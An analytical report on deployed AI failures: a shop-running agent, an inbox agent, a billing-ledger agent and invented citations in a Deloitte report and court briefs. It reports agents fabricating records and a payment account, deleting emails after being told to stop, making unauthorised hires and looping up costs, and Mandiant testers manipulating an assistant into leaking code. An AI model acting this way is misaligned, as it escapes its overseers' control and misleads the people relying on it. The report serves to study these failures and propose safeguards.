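### Resolution rates, complaints and transfers

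The incidents show that such failures can happen, but not how often. They became public because they were unusual or embarrassing, and nobody has published how many questions the same systems answered correctly. The error rate could be one false policy in 100 replies, which would be a serious problem, or one in a million, which might compare well with human staff.

Companies' own figures tend not to measure how reliably AI answers customers. Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*, reports that eight months after the incident with "Sam", Truell said Cursor had an internal AI help desk that handled about 80% of its employees' support tickets. The company evidently still found AI support useful, but employees know the product and can ask a colleague if an answer looks wrong, so the figure is a poor guide to how well AI would serve customers. A ticket counted as "handled"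 may also have received a wrong answer, as may the website inquiries that Overlake's agents "resolve".

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company receives 10,000 emails a month and AI answers 80% of them without help. If 1% of those replies contain an invented rule, 80 customers a month receive one. If one in ten of them complains, the company gets eight complaints about 8,000 AI replies. A manager who looks only at the 80% resolution rate and the 0.1% complaint rate would conclude that the system works very well. Silent errors like those Li and colleagues found in business workflows would strengthen that impression, because many support systems would count the conversations as resolved.

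Transfers to staff are just as ambiguous. A rise in transfers may mean that the model is failing more often, or that it has become better at recognizing questions it can't answer. A very low rate can mean that customers have no way to reach a person. A count of transfers also would not have shown the failure that Melanie Warrick, the cofounder of a healthcare startup, described to Goldman. Warrick, who stopped using Cursor, said its support sent the same canned and probably AI-written response several times without fixing a persistent error.

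Some companies have reportedly gone back to human staff. Shachar, who heads a security company, told Goldman that Klarna, a payments company, reversed its plan to replace all its human customer service agents in February 2025, after complaints about its chatbot's false answers. The account is second-hand and gives no complaint rate. Even if it is right, it shows that Klarna wanted people available, not that AI did worse than people on the questions it continued to answer.

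A company can get a better estimate by taking a random sample of its closed conversations, including those without complaints, and comparing every rule, price and promise in them with its actual policies. It should do the same for replies written by staff, because the employee who took Moffatt's call apparently didn't mention the rule about late requests either. The sample should include the days after a change in prices, policies or software, when invented answers are most likely. The company can also track customers who write again within a week about the same problem, since the first conversation probably didn't resolve it.

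## Agents trusted with a shop, an inbox and a ledger

An agent that can set prices, delete messages or write to a database can do harm directly, whereas a false reply usually does harm only once a customer acts on it. How much harm the agent can do depends on what the connected software lets it do, which is often more than its instructions allow.

### A shop in the office

In 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes this first phase, a joint experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was supposed to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

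Claudius decided what to stock, set the prices, answered customers on Slack and wrote emails to wholesalers. The customers and goods were real, but its email tool couldn't send real emails, so an absurd message couldn't reach an outside company. Andon Labs played the wholesaler and restocked the refrigerator.

The agent, Claudius, did parts of the job well, such as quickly finding two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that a customer wanted and refusing orders for sensitive items. But it made an error that could be serious in any company that sends invoices. Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time Claudius told them to send the money to an account it had made up. Such an account may not exist, or it may belong to a stranger who would have to agree to return the money. Anthropic doesn't report who noticed the error or whether any customers sent money to the wrong account.

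Claudius also gave away much of its margin. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and it let others use the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It offered Anthropic's employees 25% off, a discount large enough to turn some profitable sales into losses. If a drink costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3.00 (invented figures), the discount cuts the price to $2.25, and the shop loses 15 cents. When an employee pointed out that Anthropic's staff made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish the codes, but within days it was offering them again.

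The steepest fall in the shop's value came from metal cubes. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal items too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the items cost. It then bought a lot of cubes and priced them below what it had paid. The shop could raise the price for later customers but couldn't easily recover the loss on cubes it had already sold. Claudius also passed up a profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, replying only that it would keep the request in mind.

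On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that no such person worked there, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

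When employees objected, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with them that never took place, and afterwards returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know exactly what triggered the episode.

The invented meeting is more worrying than the blazer. Claudius depended on its notes because the shop's full history was too long to read at once. An agent that records a meeting or agreement that never happened may rely on that record weeks later, and a colleague who reads the notes may have no reason to doubt them.

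### Better tools and a human check on purchases

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in its second phase. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks when it lost money became rare.

Several of the changes addressed specific errors from the first phase. The inventory system now always showed what the shop had paid for each item, which made selling at a loss less likely. Claudius could also create payment links and collect money before it ordered anything. The links should also prevent errors like the invented Venmo account, because software supplies the account details instead of the model.

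Anthropic also made Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a customer who asked for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. For purchases, Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay instead of relying on instructions, so the agent had to go to a person each time.

Anthropic counts the procedures among the most useful changes, but the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, because the model, tools and instructions all changed during it. Many of the employees who were customers also grew tired of pressing for discounts.

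Adding a manager was less successful. Anthropic made another agent, Seymour Cash, chief executive, with the power to set targets and rule on requests for lenient treatment of customers. Cash refused more than a hundred of these requests but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

Cash also miscalculated how far the shop was from its revenue target. In one message, it reported a target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, but put the gap at $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. An agent that designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise was more successful, perhaps because it had a separate job.

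The two agents also came close to making an illegal contract. An employee proposed fixing the price of onions for January, and Cash suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The employee would buy the onions directly in January, and the two sides would settle any difference from the agreed price. If onions had risen to $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed $60. American law has banned such contracts since 1958, and Cash dropped the plan only after another employee explained this. A spending limit wouldn't have helped, because the sum was small and the problem was the type of contract.

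Claudius also tried to hire someone without permission. When an employee reported shoplifting, it offered that employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. On another occasion, after a vote on what to call the chief executive agent, Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir had won the job of chief executive. The people running the project had to reverse the decision.

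In each of these cases, a person stepped in before much harm was done. Most companies don't have customers who understand an agent's weaknesses and point them out, so similar errors could last longer elsewhere. But most customers don't try as hard to trick the agent as these did. When Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, reporters found creative ways to get free goods. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes the agent as "quickly manipulated".

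### Shops with a corporate card

Andon Labs has since given agents much more authority. By April 2026 it had opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells games, books and household items. An agent called Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, according to Blooloop, an attractions industry news site. AI Directory reports that Luna runs on Anthropic's models and has a corporate card, a phone, an email account and access to security cameras.

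Luna has a card, so it can buy stock without the human check that Anthropic kept for Claudius. One of its mistakes is in the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Surplus candles are a fairly cheap mistake, since a shop can sell them slowly or at a discount. Still, a person who had to approve the order might have caught it by asking how many candles a small shop sells in a month.

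Luna also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose the staff. Andon Labs runs cafés in a similar way. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that hired a barista by itself, while other agents handled purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. A bad hire is harder to undo than a bad order, because the new employee may have left another job. Fortune reports that Andon Labs has built in protections for the workers.

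Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the shop before handing it to Luna, so people made one of the commitments that would be hardest to get out of. The company's description of these businesses as having no human decision-makers is therefore not quite true of the shop.

### An inbox and a forgotten instruction

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she asked an agent running in OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she approved. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails without asking.

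Yue noticed while the agent was still working. The programmer Simon Willison describes screenshots in which she asks it at 6:00 pm what it is doing, then tells it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. It continued to issue commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini computer it was running on and shut the agent down there.

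Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a job produces more than that, the software replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, and the model continues from the summary. If the summary mentions the task of clearing out old mail but omits the order to wait, the model still has permission to delete but has no way of knowing that it should ask first.

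This would also explain why the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model can take in 200,000 tokens and an average email takes up 500. The software then has to start summarizing after about 400 emails. A test inbox of 100 emails would never reach that point, however often the user repeated the test. A company should therefore test an agent on a mailbox as large as the one it will manage.

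The explanation may be incomplete. Yue had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop. The software may have been waiting for a series of commands to finish before it passed her messages to the model, but that is only a guess.

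The fix depends on the cause. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the agent as ignoring Yue's commands. A better model may help if the model ignores an instruction that it can see. But if the software has removed the instruction, even a perfect model can't follow it, and keeping the rule in a file that the software reloads after every summary would be more useful.

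Yue may have been able to recover the emails. HackerNoon describes them as "bulk-trashed", and many mail services keep messages in the trash for several weeks before erasing them. But somebody has to notice in time and pick out the messages worth keeping. If this had happened overnight in a company's shared mailbox, the company might not have known an invoice was missing until the supplier asked about payment.

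### A ledger and one damaged value

A global financial services company let an agent read and change its billing databases to resolve anomalies in the accounting ledger. The agent ran up a bill of about $50,000 in less than an hour. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes the case without naming the company. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for a security news site in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

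According to *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), the agent came across a corrupted null value (a null normally marks an empty field in a database). The tool it used to format records failed on this value. The agent then tried repeatedly to correct the record, and each attempt involved more paid calls to other software. It made more than 15,000 calls and disrupted live transactions.

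That is at least 250 calls a minute, averaging about $3.33 each. The bill would have paid the $40-an-hour clerk from the earlier example for 1,250 hours, or about 31 full-time weeks. A clerk could also fail to repair the record, but would be unlikely to try thousands of times in an hour.

The account doesn't say who noticed or how. The money is probably gone unless the provider agreed to cancel the charges. If the agent changed any billing records, the company could restore an earlier copy of the database, but it would then have to re-enter the genuine transactions from the same period.

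Churchill, whose company runs its own agents unattended, stresses that nobody attacked this one and argues that no amount of testing against attackers would have revealed the problem. He is probably right, but testing with damaged or missing data, which software developers often do before a release, might have revealed it. A single corrupted record in a trial database could have started the same loop at a much lower cost.

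He also writes that almost every expensive agent failure follows this pattern, in which the agent works normally but has no clear limit. He gives no count, and Mandiant's report includes several cases in which attackers manipulated AI systems. As with the false answers to customers, a few publicized incidents can't show how often agents fail.

### Limits outside the agent's instructions

Yue's agent needed permission only to read her mail. The ledger agent could have proposed corrections for a person or a separate program to apply, as Churchill suggests. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletions and protected the company's records, but they wouldn't have prevented the bill, since the agent could still have made paid calls. Other limits would have helped in different ways:

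| Limit | Shop | Inbox | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Smaller losses on metal cubes | No effect | A much smaller bill |
| Human approval enforced by software | Fewer sales at a loss, if the reviewer checks costs | No unapproved deletions | No unapproved changes to records |
| Stopping when a tool fails | Little effect, because the sales went through | Little effect, because the deletions worked | Probably no loop |

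#### Spending caps

A spending cap has to take effect before the agent spends. Many companies rely on billing alerts, which can come much too late. On Amazon's cloud service, the activity log records a call within minutes, but its cost doesn't appear in the billing data until a day later, according to InfoQ (2026).

The ledger agent spent roughly $830 a minute. With a billing alert that arrived a day later, the company would have lost the full $50,000. If an alert based on the activity log had led someone to stop the agent after ten minutes, the bill would have been about $8,300. A $500 cap, checked before every call, would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls.

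Churchill recommends limiting the number of calls in a given period as well as the total budget. Limiting actions can help even when they are free. If Yue's mail software had limited the agent to 20 deletions an hour, she would probably have kept at least 180 of the emails it deleted.

A cap also has to allow for normal busy periods. If an agent's month-end work usually costs $300, a $200 cap will interrupt it every month, and staff may get used to raising the limit without asking why the agent reached it.

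#### Approval for acts that are hard to undo

An approval requirement is much stronger when the agent can't get around it. Yue's rule existed only as text in a conversation, so the agent could still delete messages after losing the rule. Anthropic's rule for purchases didn't depend on Claudius remembering it, because Claudius had no means of payment.

The newsletter of FinBox, a financial software vendor, similarly recommends putting the rules for human review in the program's code instead of the model's instructions. If the software has no permission to release funds, text hidden in a document can't make it do so.

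Asking a person to approve every action would use up most of the time the agent saves. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 20 of them hard to undo, and each approval takes 30 seconds. Approving every action would take more than eight hours, while approving only those 20 would take ten minutes. With fewer routine requests, the reviewer would also be less likely to start approving them out of habit.

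An approval request has to contain the information the reviewer needs. A request to sell a tungsten cube for $50 looks reasonable unless it also shows that the cube cost $80. Even with the right information, people can miss errors, as the physicians who reviewed AI drafts did. Having another agent review requests doesn't solve this, especially if it runs on the same model and approves 89% of them.

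Some of an agent's actions are easier to make reversible than to review. A company can set its mail software to keep messages for 30 days after an agent deletes them, or hold an agent's payments until the next afternoon so that a clerk can cancel them. These delays help only if someone checks the deleted messages and pending payments.

#### Stopping on failure

An agent should stop when a tool fails, but not every failure needs a person's attention. Retrying may fix a lost network connection but won't fix a corrupted value. A sensible rule would be to retry twice and, if the tool still fails, set the record aside, tell a person and continue with the other records. If many records fail in a row, the agent should stop the whole job.

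Churchill's company requires every job to end as shipped, blocked or killed. This prevents a job from running forever without a result. The program that starts the agent should enforce the rule, since an agent caught in a loop may not detect that it has failed.

The company also needs a way to stop an agent without relying on the agent to read a message. An administrator could use any computer or phone to withdraw the agent's access to the mailbox or database. With that control, Yue wouldn't have had to run to her Mac mini.

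#### Permissions that are still too broad

Limits can fail if they allow more than the company realizes. Pogorelec describes a test in which Mandiant's security testers targeted a company's internal AI assistant, which managed its code. They convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorized security test and gave it access to an account they controlled on GitHub, a website for storing code. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant was able to copy confidential code to the testers' account.

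The approved list named the website when it should have named the company's own accounts on it. Permission to pay "suppliers" is similarly too broad if the agent can also add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details, because a forged email could then lead it to make that change and send the payment.

A company could let the agent pay invoices of up to $2,000 without approval, but only to an account already on file. If the agent misread the supplier's $1,250.00 invoice as $12,500.00, the payment would go to a clerk for approval, but if it read $1,520.00, the payment would go through unless the software also compared the amount with the purchase order.

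## A consultancy report and court filings with invented sources

Spending caps and narrow permissions don't help when the AI's output is a document that a professional signs. The client or judge who receives it assumes that the signer has checked it. In the cases below, people reviewed some of the documents before sending them, but invented sources still got through.

### A report on welfare penalties

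*Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) is a report that Deloitte, one of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms, wrote for the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The framework penalizes people on welfare who don't meet requirements such as looking for work, and it can suspend their payments. The department gave Deloitte a contract worth about A$440,000 to check whether the framework's software followed the law and the department's own policies.

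Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works his colleagues hadn't written, according to Accounting Times. On 22 August, a journalist at the Australian Financial Review put the problem to the department, whose released emails (2025) list the suspect references:

- two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, although the report cited one of them on five different pages
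- a 2012 law journal article by Carolyn Adams that doesn't appear to exist
- a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title, which the report used to support a point about software design

Five days later, the journalist pointed out an invented quotation. The report quoted a federal judge in *Amato*, a case about the "robodebt" scheme, in which the government used automated calculations to claim money back from people on welfare. It attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's order, which has no such paragraphs. The report also misspelled the judge's name and in three places gave the reference number of an unrelated migration case. The invented quotation was a serious error because the report was about whether a welfare system was lawful.

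### How the errors got in

The department had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. But in a letter released by the Australian Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said its staff had also used AI for two "publishing related tasks" just before delivery. The tasks were to shorten an existing summary of *Amato* and to complete and format the citations using a list of sources and a style guide.

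A model told to complete a citation may supply plausible details where the real ones are missing. This can make tidying up material that people had already prepared, which was all the model had to do in both cases, less safe than it sounds. Deloitte doesn't explain exactly how the invented works got into the report. Its in-house tool ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old. A current model that can search a library catalogue might do better.

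Deloitte reviewed the output and wrote that its review "corrected some errors" but missed others. The department also checked the draft, and on 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 problems with the footnotes and formatting. Nine were about broken links and three were about page numbers. This check missed the invented books because they had no links, though it flagged some genuine sources.

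Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. The client replied that Deloitte had apologized for badly transcribed references but had never mentioned AI as the cause, and it demanded the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back. A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000, which is about 22% of the contract price. In October, the firm's chief executive apologized in a letter (Deloitte (2025)) and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

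### A correction with new errors

Deloitte sent a corrected report in late September, with a note on AI added to the methodology. It had deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references, according to the newspaper article reproduced in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). In its covering letter, Deloitte said the note recorded the agreed use of AI for technical work, which wasn't the use that had caused the errors.

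The firm said the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations. This may be true of findings that came from the code and interviews, but any statement that relied on an invented source was left without support. If no finding depended on those sources, they served mainly to make the report look well researched.

Some of the replacement references were little better. An audit in the department's files reviews each reference and lists possible substitutes. For the nonexistent article by Adams about social security, it lists her real article about the structure of the Information Commissioner's office. Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, reported that the corrected version contained new citation errors and that two academics questioned whether their work was relevant to the points it was now cited to support. The department published another corrected version in February 2026.

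The audit also shows why a spot check can be falsely reassuring. It marks 32 of the 45 entries in one of its two lists as accurate. Many of the others have minor faults such as a wrong date, but five cite sources that the department couldn't find. Somebody who checked five entries at random would have had a 54% chance of missing all five of those. Even the full audit missed an error, because it marked two citations as accurate although they place the same article by Carney in different journals.

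Deloitte also wrote a 526-page health care report for a Canadian province for nearly $1.6 million. Like the firm's Australian report, it contained errors that may have come from AI (Fortune, 2025).

### Invented citations in court

Courts provide a much longer record of invented sources, because judges write decisions about them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects these decisions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, usually a false citation. It normally excludes mere accusations, though in some of the decisions nobody confirmed the use of AI.

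On 10 October 2026, the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. In December 2025 it had listed 712, according to Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American cases. Another 587 involve lawyers, including 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

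Courts often can't tell which AI tool the lawyer used. Where they can, ChatGPT is the most common, but at least 30 entries involve products sold specifically to lawyers. A firm that bans general chatbots and buys a legal research tool therefore still has to check the citations.

The penalties vary widely, and some entries record only a warning. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 lawyer cases, with a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. The plaintiffs' briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases and contained eight invented quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). Their lawyers had not looked up the citations in a citator, a standard legal database that would have shown the cases were missing.

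Most of that sum was the other side's legal fees. The court also dismissed the clients' claims for good, as UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports. Some lawyers have temporarily lost the right to appear in court. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers, and a judge in Mississippi barred two others from her district for two years, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

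### A brief that two people had checked

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows how invented quotations can get past a firm that takes precautions. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) describes how the lawyer who signed one side's brief used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to help draft and shorten the arguments. He gave the citations to a junior attorney and a paralegal to check, then filed the brief without opening the cases or rechecking the citations himself.

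In January 2026, the other side told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and legal rules. The cases were real, but the quotations and rules weren't in them. If the two checkers only looked up whether each case existed, they would have found nothing wrong.

The next day, the lawyer filed a correction and admitted that he had used AI without verifying the citations. The correction removed the quotation marks around words attributed to the judges but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

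He knew the risks better than most lawyers. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and helped lead its training, which more than 200 employees had completed before he filed the brief. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy. In November, the judge fined him $2,500 and spared the firm because of these safeguards. Brinsa notes that the judge didn't order more training, since the lawyer had already taken several courses on the subject. Despite the policy, nobody made sure that someone had compared each quotation with the case before the brief went out.

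Human review can also miss errors if it happens before the final draft. In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a lawyer had Claude write a brief and gave it to a human law clerk, who found errors in it. The lawyer then asked Claude to fix them and trusted the result. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reports that the new version, which the clerk had not checked, contained more invented material.

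More signatures don't necessarily mean more checking. In February 2026, the US District Court for the District of Kansas found that five lawyers for one company had broken the rules by signing filings with invented or misrepresented legal sources. Each may have assumed that another had checked the sources.

### Reading and verifying

A careful reader can judge whether a document's argument is clear, consistent and plausible. But an invented source that fits the argument creates no contradiction or gap in the reasoning for the reader to find, so verifying the document requires comparing its statements with outside evidence.

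Nothing in the reference suggests that it was invented. Crawford is a real scholar, the report names a real publisher, and the subject was close to her actual work. The footnotes also gave page numbers. A detailed reference used to be some evidence that the author had opened the book, because making one up took effort and was clearly dishonest. A language model can produce one in the right form without any source, so a detailed footnote is now much weaker evidence.

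Invented quotations from real cases are harder to notice than invented cases. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a federal appeals court listed 16 invented quotations and five other misstatements in a single brief (Elrod, 2026). The lawyer attributed one of the quotations to the opponent's own brief, and also claimed that an earlier decision had reversed a penalty it had upheld.

The lawyer said the errors came from inaccurate case summaries on public legal websites. The judges checked those sites' summaries of every case in the brief and found none of the quotations. They also didn't believe her claim that she had used AI only to organize her arguments and shorten paragraphs. When they asked how she had verified her factual claims, she described no steps, so they concluded that she had taken none. They fined her $2,500, partly for being evasive.

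Different checks would catch different errors from these cases:

| Check | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the document | Contradictions and weak arguments | Invented sources that fit the argument |
| Testing the links | Web pages that don't open | Crawford's nonexistent books, which had no links |
| Looking up each source | Crawford's nonexistent books | Invented quotations from real cases |
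| Searching the source for the quotation | The words attributed to the *Amato* judge | Inaccurate paraphrases of real cases |
| Reading the cited passage in context | The penalty that the court had upheld | Important sources that the author left out |

Software can do much of the checking in the middle three rows, because the questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a catalogue lists a book or a text contains a quotation. The last check needs someone who understands the subject. In the case of the two immigration lawyers, the appeals court said it isn't enough to confirm that citations are real and roughly on topic.

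Reviewers have to open every source to verify the references. A person may need ten minutes to find a source and read the relevant passage for a reference that a model added in a second. Checking therefore cancels much of the time saved by drafting with AI, which gives reviewers a reason to skip it, in addition to automation bias.

Checking the sources in an expensive report costs little compared with the possible loss. The draft of Deloitte's report had at least 138 footnotes. At ten minutes each and an assumed A$300 an hour, checking them all would have cost about A$6,900, or 7% of the refund. A company can lower that cost by asking for fewer references and requiring the drafter to attach the relevant passage to each one. Ordinary letters need the same kind of check. If a draft tells the supplier that clause 14 of the contract allows payment after 90 days, the reviewer has to read clause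 14.

### What the counts can't show

Like the publicized false answers to customers, the cases in Charlotin's database don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers have prepared with AI.

Researchers at MIT and the University of Southern California found AI-generated text in one in five complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. The study focuses on people without a lawyer, so it offers little evidence about law firms, and it doesn't show how many of those complaints contained a false citation.

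The database also covers only errors that somebody detected and a judge discussed in a decision. Some of its growth may come from judges and opponents checking citations more closely rather than from lawyers making more errors. The counts also don't show whether AI makes citations less accurate overall, since lawyers misquoted cases before they had AI and nobody kept a comparable list.

Invented sources are probably more likely to be caught in court than in most offices, because a lawyer's opponent has a strong reason to look up the cited cases and the training to understand them. Deloitte's client had the report for seven weeks before a journalist asked about the references. An academic had noticed the errors because he happened to know his colleagues' work.
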